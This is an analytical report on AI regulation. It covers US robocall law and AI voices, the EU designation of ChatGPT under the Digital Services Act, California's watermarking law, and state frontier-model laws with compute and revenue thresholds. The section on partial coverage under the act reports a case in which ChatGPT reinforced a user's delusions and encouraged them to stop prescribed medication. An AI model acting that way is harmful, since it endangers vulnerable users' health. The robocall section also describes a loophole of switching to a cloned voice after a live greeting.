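The FCC confirmed in an August 2024 proposal, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*, that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not cover technology for answering inbound calls. If an AI agent answers a customer's call and later calls the customer back, the act applies to the second call. In both cases the customer hears the same voice and runs the same risk of mistaking it for a person, but only an outbound call interrupts someone who did not ask for it.

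A chat app is the hardest setting to classify. Courts treat ordinary text messages as calls, but a message in an app can travel over the internet to an account. Even if a court counted it as a call, the voice might still fall outside the act. In *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, the committee texted Howard a video file that downloaded automatically to his phone. On 13 January 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the text was a call, but not one made "using" a prerecorded voice, because the recipient had to play the video (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Ninth Circuit Holds that Texts Are “Calls” Under the TCPA*, 2026). EPIC, a privacy group that had urged the court to treat such messages as recorded calls, gives its view of the split decision in *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents “Choose to Listen” Exemption* (2026). A voice message that someone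 taps to hear looks very similar to Howard's video.

Backman and Taub (2026), in *“You Had Me at Hello”–Not at Playback*, take the decision to mean that the act's restriction on artificial or recorded voices applies only to calls that begin with one. An Illinois federal court had reached a similar result in October 2025, according to Burr & Forman's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call*. A man had spoken to a live operator and heard a recording only when the operator tried to transfer him, and the court held that this did not violate the act.

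These cases suggest a way around the consent rule. A worker could open each call with a greeting and then switch to the senator's cloned voice. The FCC's soundboard decision makes this legally risky, and a court might treat a sales pitch differently from the Illinois recording, which was only a notice that the number was on a do-not-call list. The method would spare people the nuisance of answering the phone to a robot, but it might increase the risk of deception, because an introduction by a real person could make the voice more believable.

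The FCC's ruling on AI voices in robocalls does not cover live callers. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024) points out that the ruling requires no consent for using AI to write text. The rule therefore covers a pharmacy's AI-voiced reminder but not a fraudster who reads out an AI-written script tailored to the victim. Other laws still forbid the fraud.

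### What trial courts may now decide for themselves

The FCC's reading of the act no longer binds the trial courts that hear most lawsuits under it. The change came from a lawsuit by McLaughlin Chiropractic, a medical practice, against the drug distributor McKesson over unwanted faxes, which the same act restricts. During the case, the FCC decided that the act did not cover faxes received through an online service. The trial judge treated that decision as binding, which left McLaughlin with claims over 12 faxes, worth $6,000, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins (2025).

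The Hobbs Act sends direct challenges to FCC orders to the appeals courts, and lower courts had taken that to mean that a trial judge could not question an order in an ordinary lawsuit. *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision on agencies' readings of statutes, left that obstacle in place. On 20 June 2025 the Supreme Court rejected the lower courts' reading by 6 votes to 3 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*. According to SCOTUSblog's summary of the holding, trial courts must interpret the law themselves while giving "appropriate respect" to the agency's view.

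A company sued over an AI call can now argue that the FCC misread the word "artificial". That argument looks weak, because a synthetic voice fits the ordinary meaning of the word, and in 2023 the Ninth Circuit had already described an artificial voice as including one "originated by artificial intelligence". The FCC's position on calls that mix people and machines is more open to challenge, because it rests on the agency's reasoning about soundboards, and courts have begun to make their own distinctions there. No court appears to have ruled since June 2025 on a contested claim that an AI voice is not artificial.

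### The cases against the New Hampshire caller

The closest thing to such a ruling is the civil case against Kramer. Three voters and the League sued him under the telephone act, the Voting Rights Act and two state laws on political calls. He never appeared, so the court took the plaintiffs' allegations as true. In October 2025 a magistrate judge recommended finding him liable on every claim. Kramer had not dialled the numbers himself, but the judge held him responsible for the companies that did.

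The judge recommended awarding each voter $500 under the telephone act and $2,000 under the state laws, then tripling the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. All three voters had recognized the call as a fake and still voted. The judge did not discuss the FCC's allowance for political calls to landlines in the recommendation, and Kramer was not there to raise it. Later in 2025 the court entered judgment against him on all four claims and permanently barred him from sending such calls, the League of Women Voters reported. The three companies had already settled.

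The much larger penalty came under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009. In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under that act for falsifying the number that appeared on nearly 10,000 calls with intent to defraud and cause harm. The act would have applied in the same way if he had hired an impressionist. Kramer admitted creating the calls, but a state jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The charges were voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, according to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025).

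Each voter's award included only $1,500 under the telephone act, even after tripling. But damages accrue for every call, so at the same rate nearly 10,000 calls would cost the caller close to $15 million if every recipient won a claim. Few people sue over one call, so the threat to callers depends mostly on class actions and on state attorneys general, who can also sue under the act.

### Two proposals and the limits of the FCC's powers

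In August 2024 the FCC proposed rules specifically for AI calls. The rules would have defined an "AI-generated call" as an outbound call that uses machine learning or similar computing to produce its voice or text. Callers would have had to tell people, when asking for consent, that their consent might cover AI calls, and to disclose the AI voice at the start of each call.

The second duty would help someone who agreed years ago to recorded messages from a bank and now hears a lifelike agent. It would not cover the settings in the table that the act leaves out, because the definition still covers only the same channel. EPIC wanted a trigger closer to the harm, requiring explicit consent and disclosure for calls that are interactive or that clone a voice to misrepresent the caller. It also wanted to exclude the synthetic voices that some people with disabilities use to speak, and the FCC also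 proposed protecting those callers.

The FCC's separate proposal on political ads, *Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* (2024), covered radio and television stations, cable operators and satellite services. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a station would ask each political advertiser whether an ad contained AI-generated content. If the answer was yes, the station would announce this just before or during the ad and record it in its public political file. The duty covered ads about issues as well as candidates, so it would have applied to the senator's radio ad. It depended on the advertiser's own answer, a weakness it shared with the EU's system for political ads.

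Cooley's *FCC Proposes to Define 'AI-Generated Content'* (2024) notes that the proposed rules would not apply to streaming platforms such as Netflix, Hulu and Peacock. A viewer could see a labelled ad on a local station, then see the same ad without a label in a streaming app on the same television. This gap reflects the limits of the FCC's authority rather than a judgment about where AI ads do most harm. Congress gave the FCC authority over broadcasting, cable and satellite, and the agency acknowledged that it had none over streaming, according to ABC News' *FCC pursues new rules for AI in political ads*. Campaigns were already moving money to streaming, and a label that applied only to older media would have given them another reason to do so.

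Some critics thought even the narrower rule went too far. FIRE, a free-speech group, argued that the FCC had no power to adopt it. The commissioners voted 3 to 2 along party lines to propose it. Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner who is now the FCC's chairman, linked the plan to the Democratic National Committee and objected to new controls on political speech "at the eleventh hour", in his *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (2024). No commissioner dissented from the proposal on telephone calls. Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule by early December 2026.

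### A request to drop consent for political calls

The dispute in 2026 was over whether to loosen the consent rule. On 31 August, Club for Growth, a conservative group that planned to spend $175 million on the midterm elections, asked the FCC to let callers make noncommercial political calls to cellphones with artificial voices, including AI voices, without consent. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) opened the request to public comment four days later.

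The group argues that its calls are not really robocalls, because a person dials the number before an AI agent conducts the interview (Shepardson, *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls*, 2026). That argument conflicts with the FCC's position that the act covers artificial voices even when a worker is present. The group also said the change could help callers reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), an Associated Press story. Its president, David McIntosh, asked why political speech should have less freedom than calls about package deliveries, bank accounts and doctor's appointments, which the FCC treats more leniently.

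McIntosh's complaint about unequal treatment is serious, but removing the other exemptions would address it equally well. In 2020 political consultants persuaded the Supreme Court that Congress had wrongly favoured calls collecting government debts, and the Court struck down the exception for those calls but left the general ban in place. The FCC's power to grant this kind of exemption is also limited. The calls must be free to the recipient, and since 2019 any exemption must limit who may call, whom they may call and how often.

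Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, objected to a change "at the 11th hour", much as Carr had objected to the broadcast proposal two years earlier. Opponents worried about deception as well as nuisance. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought an exemption would weaken a major deterrent. In 2020 two political operatives sent calls to majority-Black areas that falsely warned that voting by mail could lead to arrest, and the FCC fined them about $5.1 million under the telephone act. Without a consent requirement, prosecutors and regulators would have to rely more on laws against voter intimidation and false caller ID, which require proof of more than an unwanted call.

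Comments closed on 19 October. An FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026). Campaigns therefore apparently still needed consent to send AI voices to cellphones during the midterms.

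## The EU Digital Services Act: 45 million users and the designation of ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, governs online services that carry, store or help people find other people's information. Its strictest duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whereas a single robocall can break the American telephone act. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed OpenAI's ChatGPT under the act's strictest duties, making it the first AI chatbot to be covered by them. The Commission relied on ChatGPT's ability to search the web, which leaves the status of ordinary conversations with the chatbot unsettled.

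### A legal category and a number

The Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and online search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An online platform stores information that its users supply and spreads it to the public at their request, as a social network or a marketplace does. An online search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites. The extra duties apply only after the Commission designates the service as a "very large" platform or search engine under Article 33, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

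Lawmakers chose 45 million because it is about a tenth of the EU's population. The relevant recital, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 76*, treats a tenth as a share large enough for a service's failings to affect the EU as a whole. The exact figure is a matter of convenience, but it goes out of date much more slowly than thresholds based on computing power. The Commission has to adjust it if the EU's population changes by at least 5 percent from its 2020 level, and by late 2025 the population had grown by only 2.7 million.

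In November 2025 the Commission reviewed the threshold in its report on *the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) and found it well calibrated. It had designated more services, of more kinds, than it expected. It also pointed to Temu and Shein, which had not offered online marketplaces in the EU when the act passed and came under the strictest duties within about a year of starting. These examples show that the threshold covers fast-growing services, but they are all above it, so they cannot show whether smaller services do comparable harm. The next review is due by November 2027.

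Companies count their own users. Every platform and search engine, apart from small firms, has to publish its monthly average over the past six months, so a brief surge does not push a service over the 45 million threshold. The European Commission can ask how a company reached its figure. In its list of designated services, the Commission states that it has not endorsed the companies' methods, and for Pornhub it uses its own finding that the site has more than 45 million users. Regulators therefore have more room to contest a user count than a reported figure for training compute.

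The counting method matters most for services near the 45 million threshold. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users but 132.5 million logged-out visits. The game platform Roblox reports 46.6 million users, and the adult site XNXX reports exactly 45 million.

### What designation adds

Smaller platforms and search engines already have general duties, and ChatGPT had them before August 2026. Designation requires a company to do the following as well:

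- assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them
- take measures to reduce those risks
- undergo an independent audit every year
- give approved researchers access to data
- publish more about how its systems rank and recommend content
- keep a public repository of the ads it shows

The risks include illegal content and harm to minors, physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. They arise from the design of the service as well as from what people post, so a large platform has to consider election deepfakes that spread for free, which a payment trigger would miss. But the platform only has to manage the overall risk, not label or remove every such video, and a harmful video that is legal may well stay online.

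A company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), whose three authors wanted the Commission to designate ChatGPT, cites estimates that compliance costs a single large platform up to 260 million euros a year, which a small company could not afford.

The Commission fined Temu 200 million euros in May 2026, two years after designating it, for failing to properly assess the risks of illegal products. At the same pace, a first fine for ChatGPT would come in the second half of 2028.

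### Ten months to classify ChatGPT

OpenAI's published figures cover only ChatGPT's search features. The first two come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

| Six months ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
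| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

OpenAI published the figure of 120.4 million users on 22 October 2025, and the Commission designated ChatGPT just over ten months later. The Commission had designated Shein only about two months after the company reported 108 million users. ChatGPT's figure was more than two and a half times the threshold, but the Commission was still deciding whether ChatGPT belonged to either legal category.

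Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reported that the Commission aimed to finish its assessment in the first quarter of 2026. The Commission was still deciding whether ChatGPT qualified at the end of April, according to *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026). In July a Commission spokesman said only that a designation could "come sooner or later", according to *ChatGPT, Roblox set for the EU's strictest platform rules* (Stan, 2026). The United States was also threatening trade measures over EU technology rules, but it is not clear that this pressure slowed the decision.

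One legal difficulty was that the act regulates intermediaries, which pass on or store information that other people provide, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers. Philipp Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that a large generative model therefore cannot be a hosting service, meaning a service that stores information at a user's request. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, reply that users supply their prompts and expect ChatGPT to store them, since they return to old conversations. This makes ChatGPT a hosting service in a narrow sense, but few people worry mainly about stored prompts. A better answer to Hacker is that the act plainly covers traditional search engines, even though they do not fit neatly into its types of intermediary either.

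The other difficulty was whether writing an answer counts as searching. The definition allows a search engine to return results "in any format", so it does not require a list of links. A recital in the EU's separate AI Act also states that a chatbot may be providing a search engine if it searches the web and combines what it finds into a single answer. ChatGPT does this when it looks something up. The case for designating this function was therefore strong, though Verfassungsblog noted in February 2026 that no court had yet applied the definition to generative AI.

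Answers that ChatGPT gives without searching are harder to classify. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that these should count too, because the model has absorbed much of the web in training and answers the same kinds of question. They compare the knowledge stored in a model to a search engine's index, its organized record of web pages. The comparison helps explain why people use both for the same purpose, but it stretches the definition of a search engine, because a model answering from memory searches no websites. On this view, almost any general chatbot would be a search engine.

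The European Commission's press release, reproduced as *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to prompts "including by searching the web". The full decision was still unpublished in early November 2026, so this brief explanation is the main public guide to the Commission's reasoning.

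OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The deadline is four months after the day the Commission notified the company, though some reports give the end of December. The new duties will start more than fourteen months after OpenAI first reported a user number above the 45 million threshold.

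### Services that fall only partly under the act

Many large services combine functions that the act treats differently. The Commission designated WhatsApp on 26 January 2026 because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to anyone who chooses to follow. Channels averaged 51.7 million EU users in the first half of 2025, according to PYMNTS. Many more people use WhatsApp for private messages, but the Commission distinguished these from Channels (Lacourt, 2026, *European Commission designates Whatsapp as a VLOP under the DSA*). According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the two differ because private messages go to a limited number of people whom the sender chooses, while an open channel can reach anyone.

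The online clothes shop Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only the second activity makes it a platform. It reports 74.5 million monthly users for its shop but only 26.8 million for other sellers' content, which would put it well below the 45 million threshold. It challenged its designation and lost in the EU's General Court in September 2025, because it could not separate the users who had seen other sellers' information from those who had not. A company that wants the Commission to count only some of its users therefore needs records showing which ones.

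ChatGPT users can move between the two functions without noticing. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico's report that the designation leaves most conversations largely uncovered. Asking ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the act, but discussing whom to vote for may not, even though ChatGPT could spread false information in either case.

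The act supports both a narrow and a broad reading. One recital says that if a company offers several services, the rules apply only to those within the act's scope, which favours treating search separately. But Article 34, reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function could count as a related system. In its press release, the Commission also claims the power to investigate "any related system" where applicable.

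The broad reading is most convincing when the chat and the search work together, for instance when ChatGPT discusses candidates it has just looked up. It is weaker when a lonely user talks to the chatbot for hours and it never searches the web, yet some of the most serious reported harm has occurred in such conversations. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a New York Times investigation of a case in which ChatGPT reinforced a user's delusions and encouraged them to stop taking prescribed medication. The act's list of risks includes harm to mental well-being, but whether OpenAI has to assess such conversations depends on a phrase that the Commission and the courts have not yet interpreted for chatbots.

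Stan argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have given OpenAI the legal protection that platforms have for content their users upload, and would have implied that the chatbot's answers are other people's material. The risk seems smaller than that, because the act's recitals say that the protection does not extend to information the company itself provides. OpenAI would therefore have had difficulty claiming it for text its own model wrote, whatever the label.

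Part of ChatGPT may nevertheless be a platform. Paying users can build and publish customized versions of the chatbot, called custom GPTs. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that this meets the definition, because users supply the instructions and ChatGPT makes the result available to the public. OpenAI could answer that custom GPTs are a minor feature of a larger service, which the act exempts in some circumstances. Nobody outside the company knows how many people use them, so it is also unclear whether they reach the threshold of 45 million users.

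### What falls outside

A service with fewer than 45 million users has none of the extra duties, however much harm it does. ChatGPT was 3.7 million users below that threshold in the spring of 2025. A companion chatbot with 2 million users, most of them teenagers, would be far below it, and if the chatbot neither searched the web nor published what its users wrote, it would not count as a search engine or an online platform at any size. A service can also lose its designation. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, an adult site, on 27 May 2025 after its user numbers fell, and opened an investigation of the site the same day. The investigation continued, with preliminary findings in March 2026, but the extra duties stopped four months after the decision to end the designation.

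Developers also sell other businesses access to their models. Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant on OpenAI's model. Its customers are not users of ChatGPT search, and an assistant that discusses only the company's own holidays does not search the whole web. If a thousand companies each built such an assistant for 100,000 people, the model would serve up to 100 million people without any one service reaching the 45 million threshold. To cover this, the law would have to regulate the model itself, as the AI Act does by placing duties on model developers.

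A model does come under the Digital Services Act if a company builds it into a service that the Commission has already designated. The social network X includes xAI's chatbot Grok, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok under X's designation, without first having to count Grok's users.

People can also download some models and run them on their own computers. No company then provides a continuing service, so there is no monthly user number to report and nobody who could assess the risks of use. The platform rules also exclude private messaging, because lawmakers wanted to leave personal communication alone. This protects privacy, but a fake recording can reach millions of people as they forward it from one closed group to another. The act counts a group as public if anyone can join without a person approving them, so the exemption does not cover every large chat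 group.

### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads in Europe in August 2026 to users of the free version of ChatGPT and of Go, a cheaper subscription. It chooses them by the topic of the conversation, the user's general location and the type of device, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Once the new duties start, Article 39 will require OpenAI to keep a searchable public repository of these ads. The repository will have to show each ad's content, who was behind it, when it ran, the main criteria for choosing its audience and how many people it reached. Each entry must stay available for a year after the ad last appeared.

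For this purpose, the act defines an advertisement as a message that a service shows in return for payment to promote it. Very large platforms must also list posts that their users have declared to be commercial, but the main test is payment to the service. Suppose a hotel chain pays for an ad beneath ChatGPT's answer about holidays in Portugal, and the answer itself recommends a rival hotel without payment. The repository will list only the chain's ad. The rival may have redesigned its website to make chatbots mention it, a growing practice according to Lorente and Gardhouse, or paid a consultant to do so. Neither method would create an entry, because OpenAI received no money.

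The repository will also leave out the conversation around an ad, as it should, since conversations can be very private. Researchers will be able to find out that a diet company targeted conversations about weight loss, but not whether ChatGPT's answer made the company's claims sound more credible. To learn that, they would have to run their own test conversations or use the act's data access provisions.

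In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for failings in its ad repository.

### California's threshold of one million

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024, SB 942, also depends on user numbers. It applies to anyone who creates a generative AI system that has more than 1 million monthly visitors or users and is publicly accessible in the state. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed the act's start from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026.

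The California law deals with a much narrower problem than the EU's. A company above the threshold must offer a free tool that lets people check whether its system made a particular image, video or audio clip. It must also embed a hidden marker in such content and give users the option of a visible label. The law does not cover text, so it applies to ChatGPT's pictures but not its written answers. The EU, by contrast, designated ChatGPT for a function that mostly produces text.

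One million users is a low threshold for a popular AI service, and the law does not require the users to be Californians. AB 2655, the state's blocked law on election deepfakes, counted only users in California. The lower number is easier to justify because the duties are lighter. Adding a marker to an image costs far less than auditing an entire service every year.

The laws also differ in who decides that a company has passed the user threshold. In the EU, companies publish their user numbers and the Commission makes a formal decision, which is slow but sets a definite starting date. In California the duties apply automatically, and the law neither requires companies to publish user numbers nor explains how to calculate a monthly figure. A company just over the threshold may not know it, and the state's attorney general would have to obtain the figures before proving a violation. The penalty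 is 5,000 dollars per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

California's law goes further than the EU's in one respect. If a company above the threshold licenses its system to another business, the contract must require that business to keep the system's ability to add the hidden marker. Even if the travel company had few customers, they would have this protection for any pictures its assistant made. The rule still applies only if the original developer has more than 1 million users. Someone who releases a model for download may be unable to count its users reliably, so the threshold, like the EU's, is hard to apply to such models.

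## California, New York and Illinois: 10^26 training operations and a revenue line

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models that, unlike rules based on user numbers, can apply before anyone uses a model. They cover developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, but the heaviest duties fall only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The compute figure comes from a federal order that President Trump has since revoked. Better training methods have let developers build leading models with less computation, while cheaper computation brings 10^26 operations within reach of more companies.

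### From a federal order to three state laws

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold in force, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. The order required developers to report to the federal government on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No model on the market had reached that figure at the time, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

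The threshold was a little above the computation used to train the largest models of the time. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, gives leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most about 3 × 10^14 operations a second. If the chips averaged a third of that speed, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The largest models were using four to five times more computation each year, so developers could expect to reach 10^26 fairly soon. xAI was probably the first to do so, with Grok 3 in February 2025.

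In February 2024 the Californian state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also required that the training had cost more than $100 million. The bill would also have made developers liable for some harms, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, counts among its most controversial provisions. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He asked whether the state should instead "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors", meaning cost and computation.

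A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute figure. He had convened a group of experts after the veto, and Wiener used their recommendations to expand SB 53 into a transparency bill in July 2025, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. SB 53 has no liability provision like SB 1047's and mostly requires developers to publish and report information. The trigger barely changed while the duties became much lighter, so the duties were probably the larger obstacle to Newsom signing SB 1047.

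New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, in a form that would have barred the release of models posing certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing changes with the legislature, and amendments in March 2026 replaced its definitions with California's. According to the Center for Data Innovation, New York dropped its coverage of distilled models and a requirement that the computation cost at least $100 million. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) welcomed the act, saying it "harmonizes directly with existing rules". In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

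| Measure | Compute test | Money test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal executive order, October 2023 | More than 10^26 | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed |
| California SB 53, 2025 | More than 10^26 | Company revenue above $500 million, for the heaviest duties | Signed September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | More than 10^26, or distilled from such a model | Compute cost above $100 million | Amended March 2026 |
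| New York RAISE Act, amended | More than 10^26 | As in California | Signed |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | More than 10^26 | As in California | Signed July 2026 |

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

The main technical argument for the trigger is that models generally improve as developers use more computation to train them. Under what researchers call scaling laws, a model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve as computation, training data and model size grow together. Its practical abilities improve less predictably. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions could hardly add or multiply. The skill appeared at about 2 × 10^22 operations and then kept improving. Some researchers think such jumps partly reflect how the tests are scored. But if a dangerous skill can appear in a similar way, testing a smaller model will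 not reliably reveal it, so lawmakers have a reason to want developers to examine each larger model more closely.

Compute also has a practical advantage over user numbers or revenue as a trigger, because a developer has to plan for it months ahead. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each completing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a leading training chip of 2023 and 2024.

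- All the chips together complete 10,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second.
- Reaching 10^26 takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 25 million seconds, or about 289 days.

With 100,000 chips the run would take 29 days. Either way, the developer knows before starting roughly whether the model will exceed the threshold.

The training run in the same example uses about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Few startups and no ordinary university department could pay that, so the trigger spares small firms. At $1 per chip-hour, the run would cost $69 million. A law with a $100 million floor, like SB 1047 or the first version of New York's act, would cover the model at the higher price but not at the lower one. New York has since dropped its floor, so cheaper computation won't take models out of the law's scope. Smaller companies will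 come under the law, though, which makes the revenue test more important.

### What SB 53 covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The federal order had a separate threshold of 10^23 for models of DNA and RNA. California's law has no such threshold, so a specialized biology model probably falls outside it however much computation its developer used.

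California's SB 53 counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, does not mention the computation that other models use to produce training data or grade answers (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computation on it. Because intention is enough, the law can apply from the first day of training. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. A small laboratory inside a large group therefore counts as large,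 but the revenue of an investor without control is not included.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines that as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks that the model carries out without human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

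Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing these risks, called a frontier AI framework. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state.

| Developer | Training compute of its largest model | Revenue last year | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | 3 × 10^26 | $10 billion | Large frontier developer, with all the duties |
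| Well-funded startup | 2 × 10^26 | $50 million | Frontier developer, with the basic duties |
| Established company with an efficient model | 5 × 10^25 | $10 billion | Not covered |
| Startup that adapts another company's frontier model | 10^24 of its own | $50 million | Probably not covered |

The startup in the second row may have raised billions of dollars from investors and may own a model as able as the established laboratory's. Revenue is a good measure of whether a company can afford compliance, but a weak indicator of what its model can do. The revenue test also lags growth, so a company whose revenue rises from $200 million to $3 billion in one year has the lighter duties until the following January.

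The last row depends on how each state defines a frontier developer. California's definition refers to computation that "the person has used", which seems to exclude someone who downloads a finished model and adjusts it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a shorter definition. In the engrossed version of SB 315 (the text before final passage), it covers a person who trains a frontier model using computing power that meets the specification. A court would probably read the two alike, but the Illinois wording gives a cautious startup more reason to worry.

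The report that developers must publish does not have to include training compute. A company can therefore conclude privately that its model used 9 × 10^25 operations and publish nothing, leaving outsiders no figure to dispute. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, platforms must publish their user numbers even when these are below the threshold.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, the three state laws share this structure, and Illinois adds the first requirement for independent audits. Large frontier developers need an audit every year from 2028. Illinois also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the laws apply to any developer whose models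 people in those states can use, in effect every major developer in the world.

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compares the three laws. He considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good reason to let companies write their own frameworks. It applies equally to the definition of which companies must write one, but the legislatures based that definition on a fixed number.

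### GPT-5: a better model with less training

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times the computation of the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computation in AI, estimates that GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

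Epoch AI does not give a total for GPT-5, but its other figures suggest that the model fell below 10^26 training operations. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's computation. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, those models used less than 6 × 10^25. A company could therefore compete for the lead in 2025 without reaching the trigger in California's law.

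Reasoning training explains this. It is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model works through problems step by step. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods allowed a developer to cut pre-training about tenfold and still reach the same performance, though it calls this a rough figure that varies with the test. The table applies this estimate to three hypothetical models. The first is built the old way, with 100 times as much pre-training as later training.

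| Model | Pre-training | Later training | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: old methods | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.21 × 10^26 | Yes |
| B: reasoning training, same ability as A | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | No |
| C: as B, with ten times the later training, and abler than A | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 | No |

SB 53 counts later training, but Model C's total is still only a quarter of the threshold with all of its later training included. The law gives every operation the same weight, although an operation spent on reasoning training can add far more ability than one spent on pre-training.

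The early evidence came from OpenAI's o1 in 2024. In 2025, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared it with GPT-4o, the model they believed it was built on. On a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77 percent, though o1's additional training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Much stronger models have since replaced o1 at the frontier, and developers have increased their spending on reasoning training so quickly that it is no longer a small addition.

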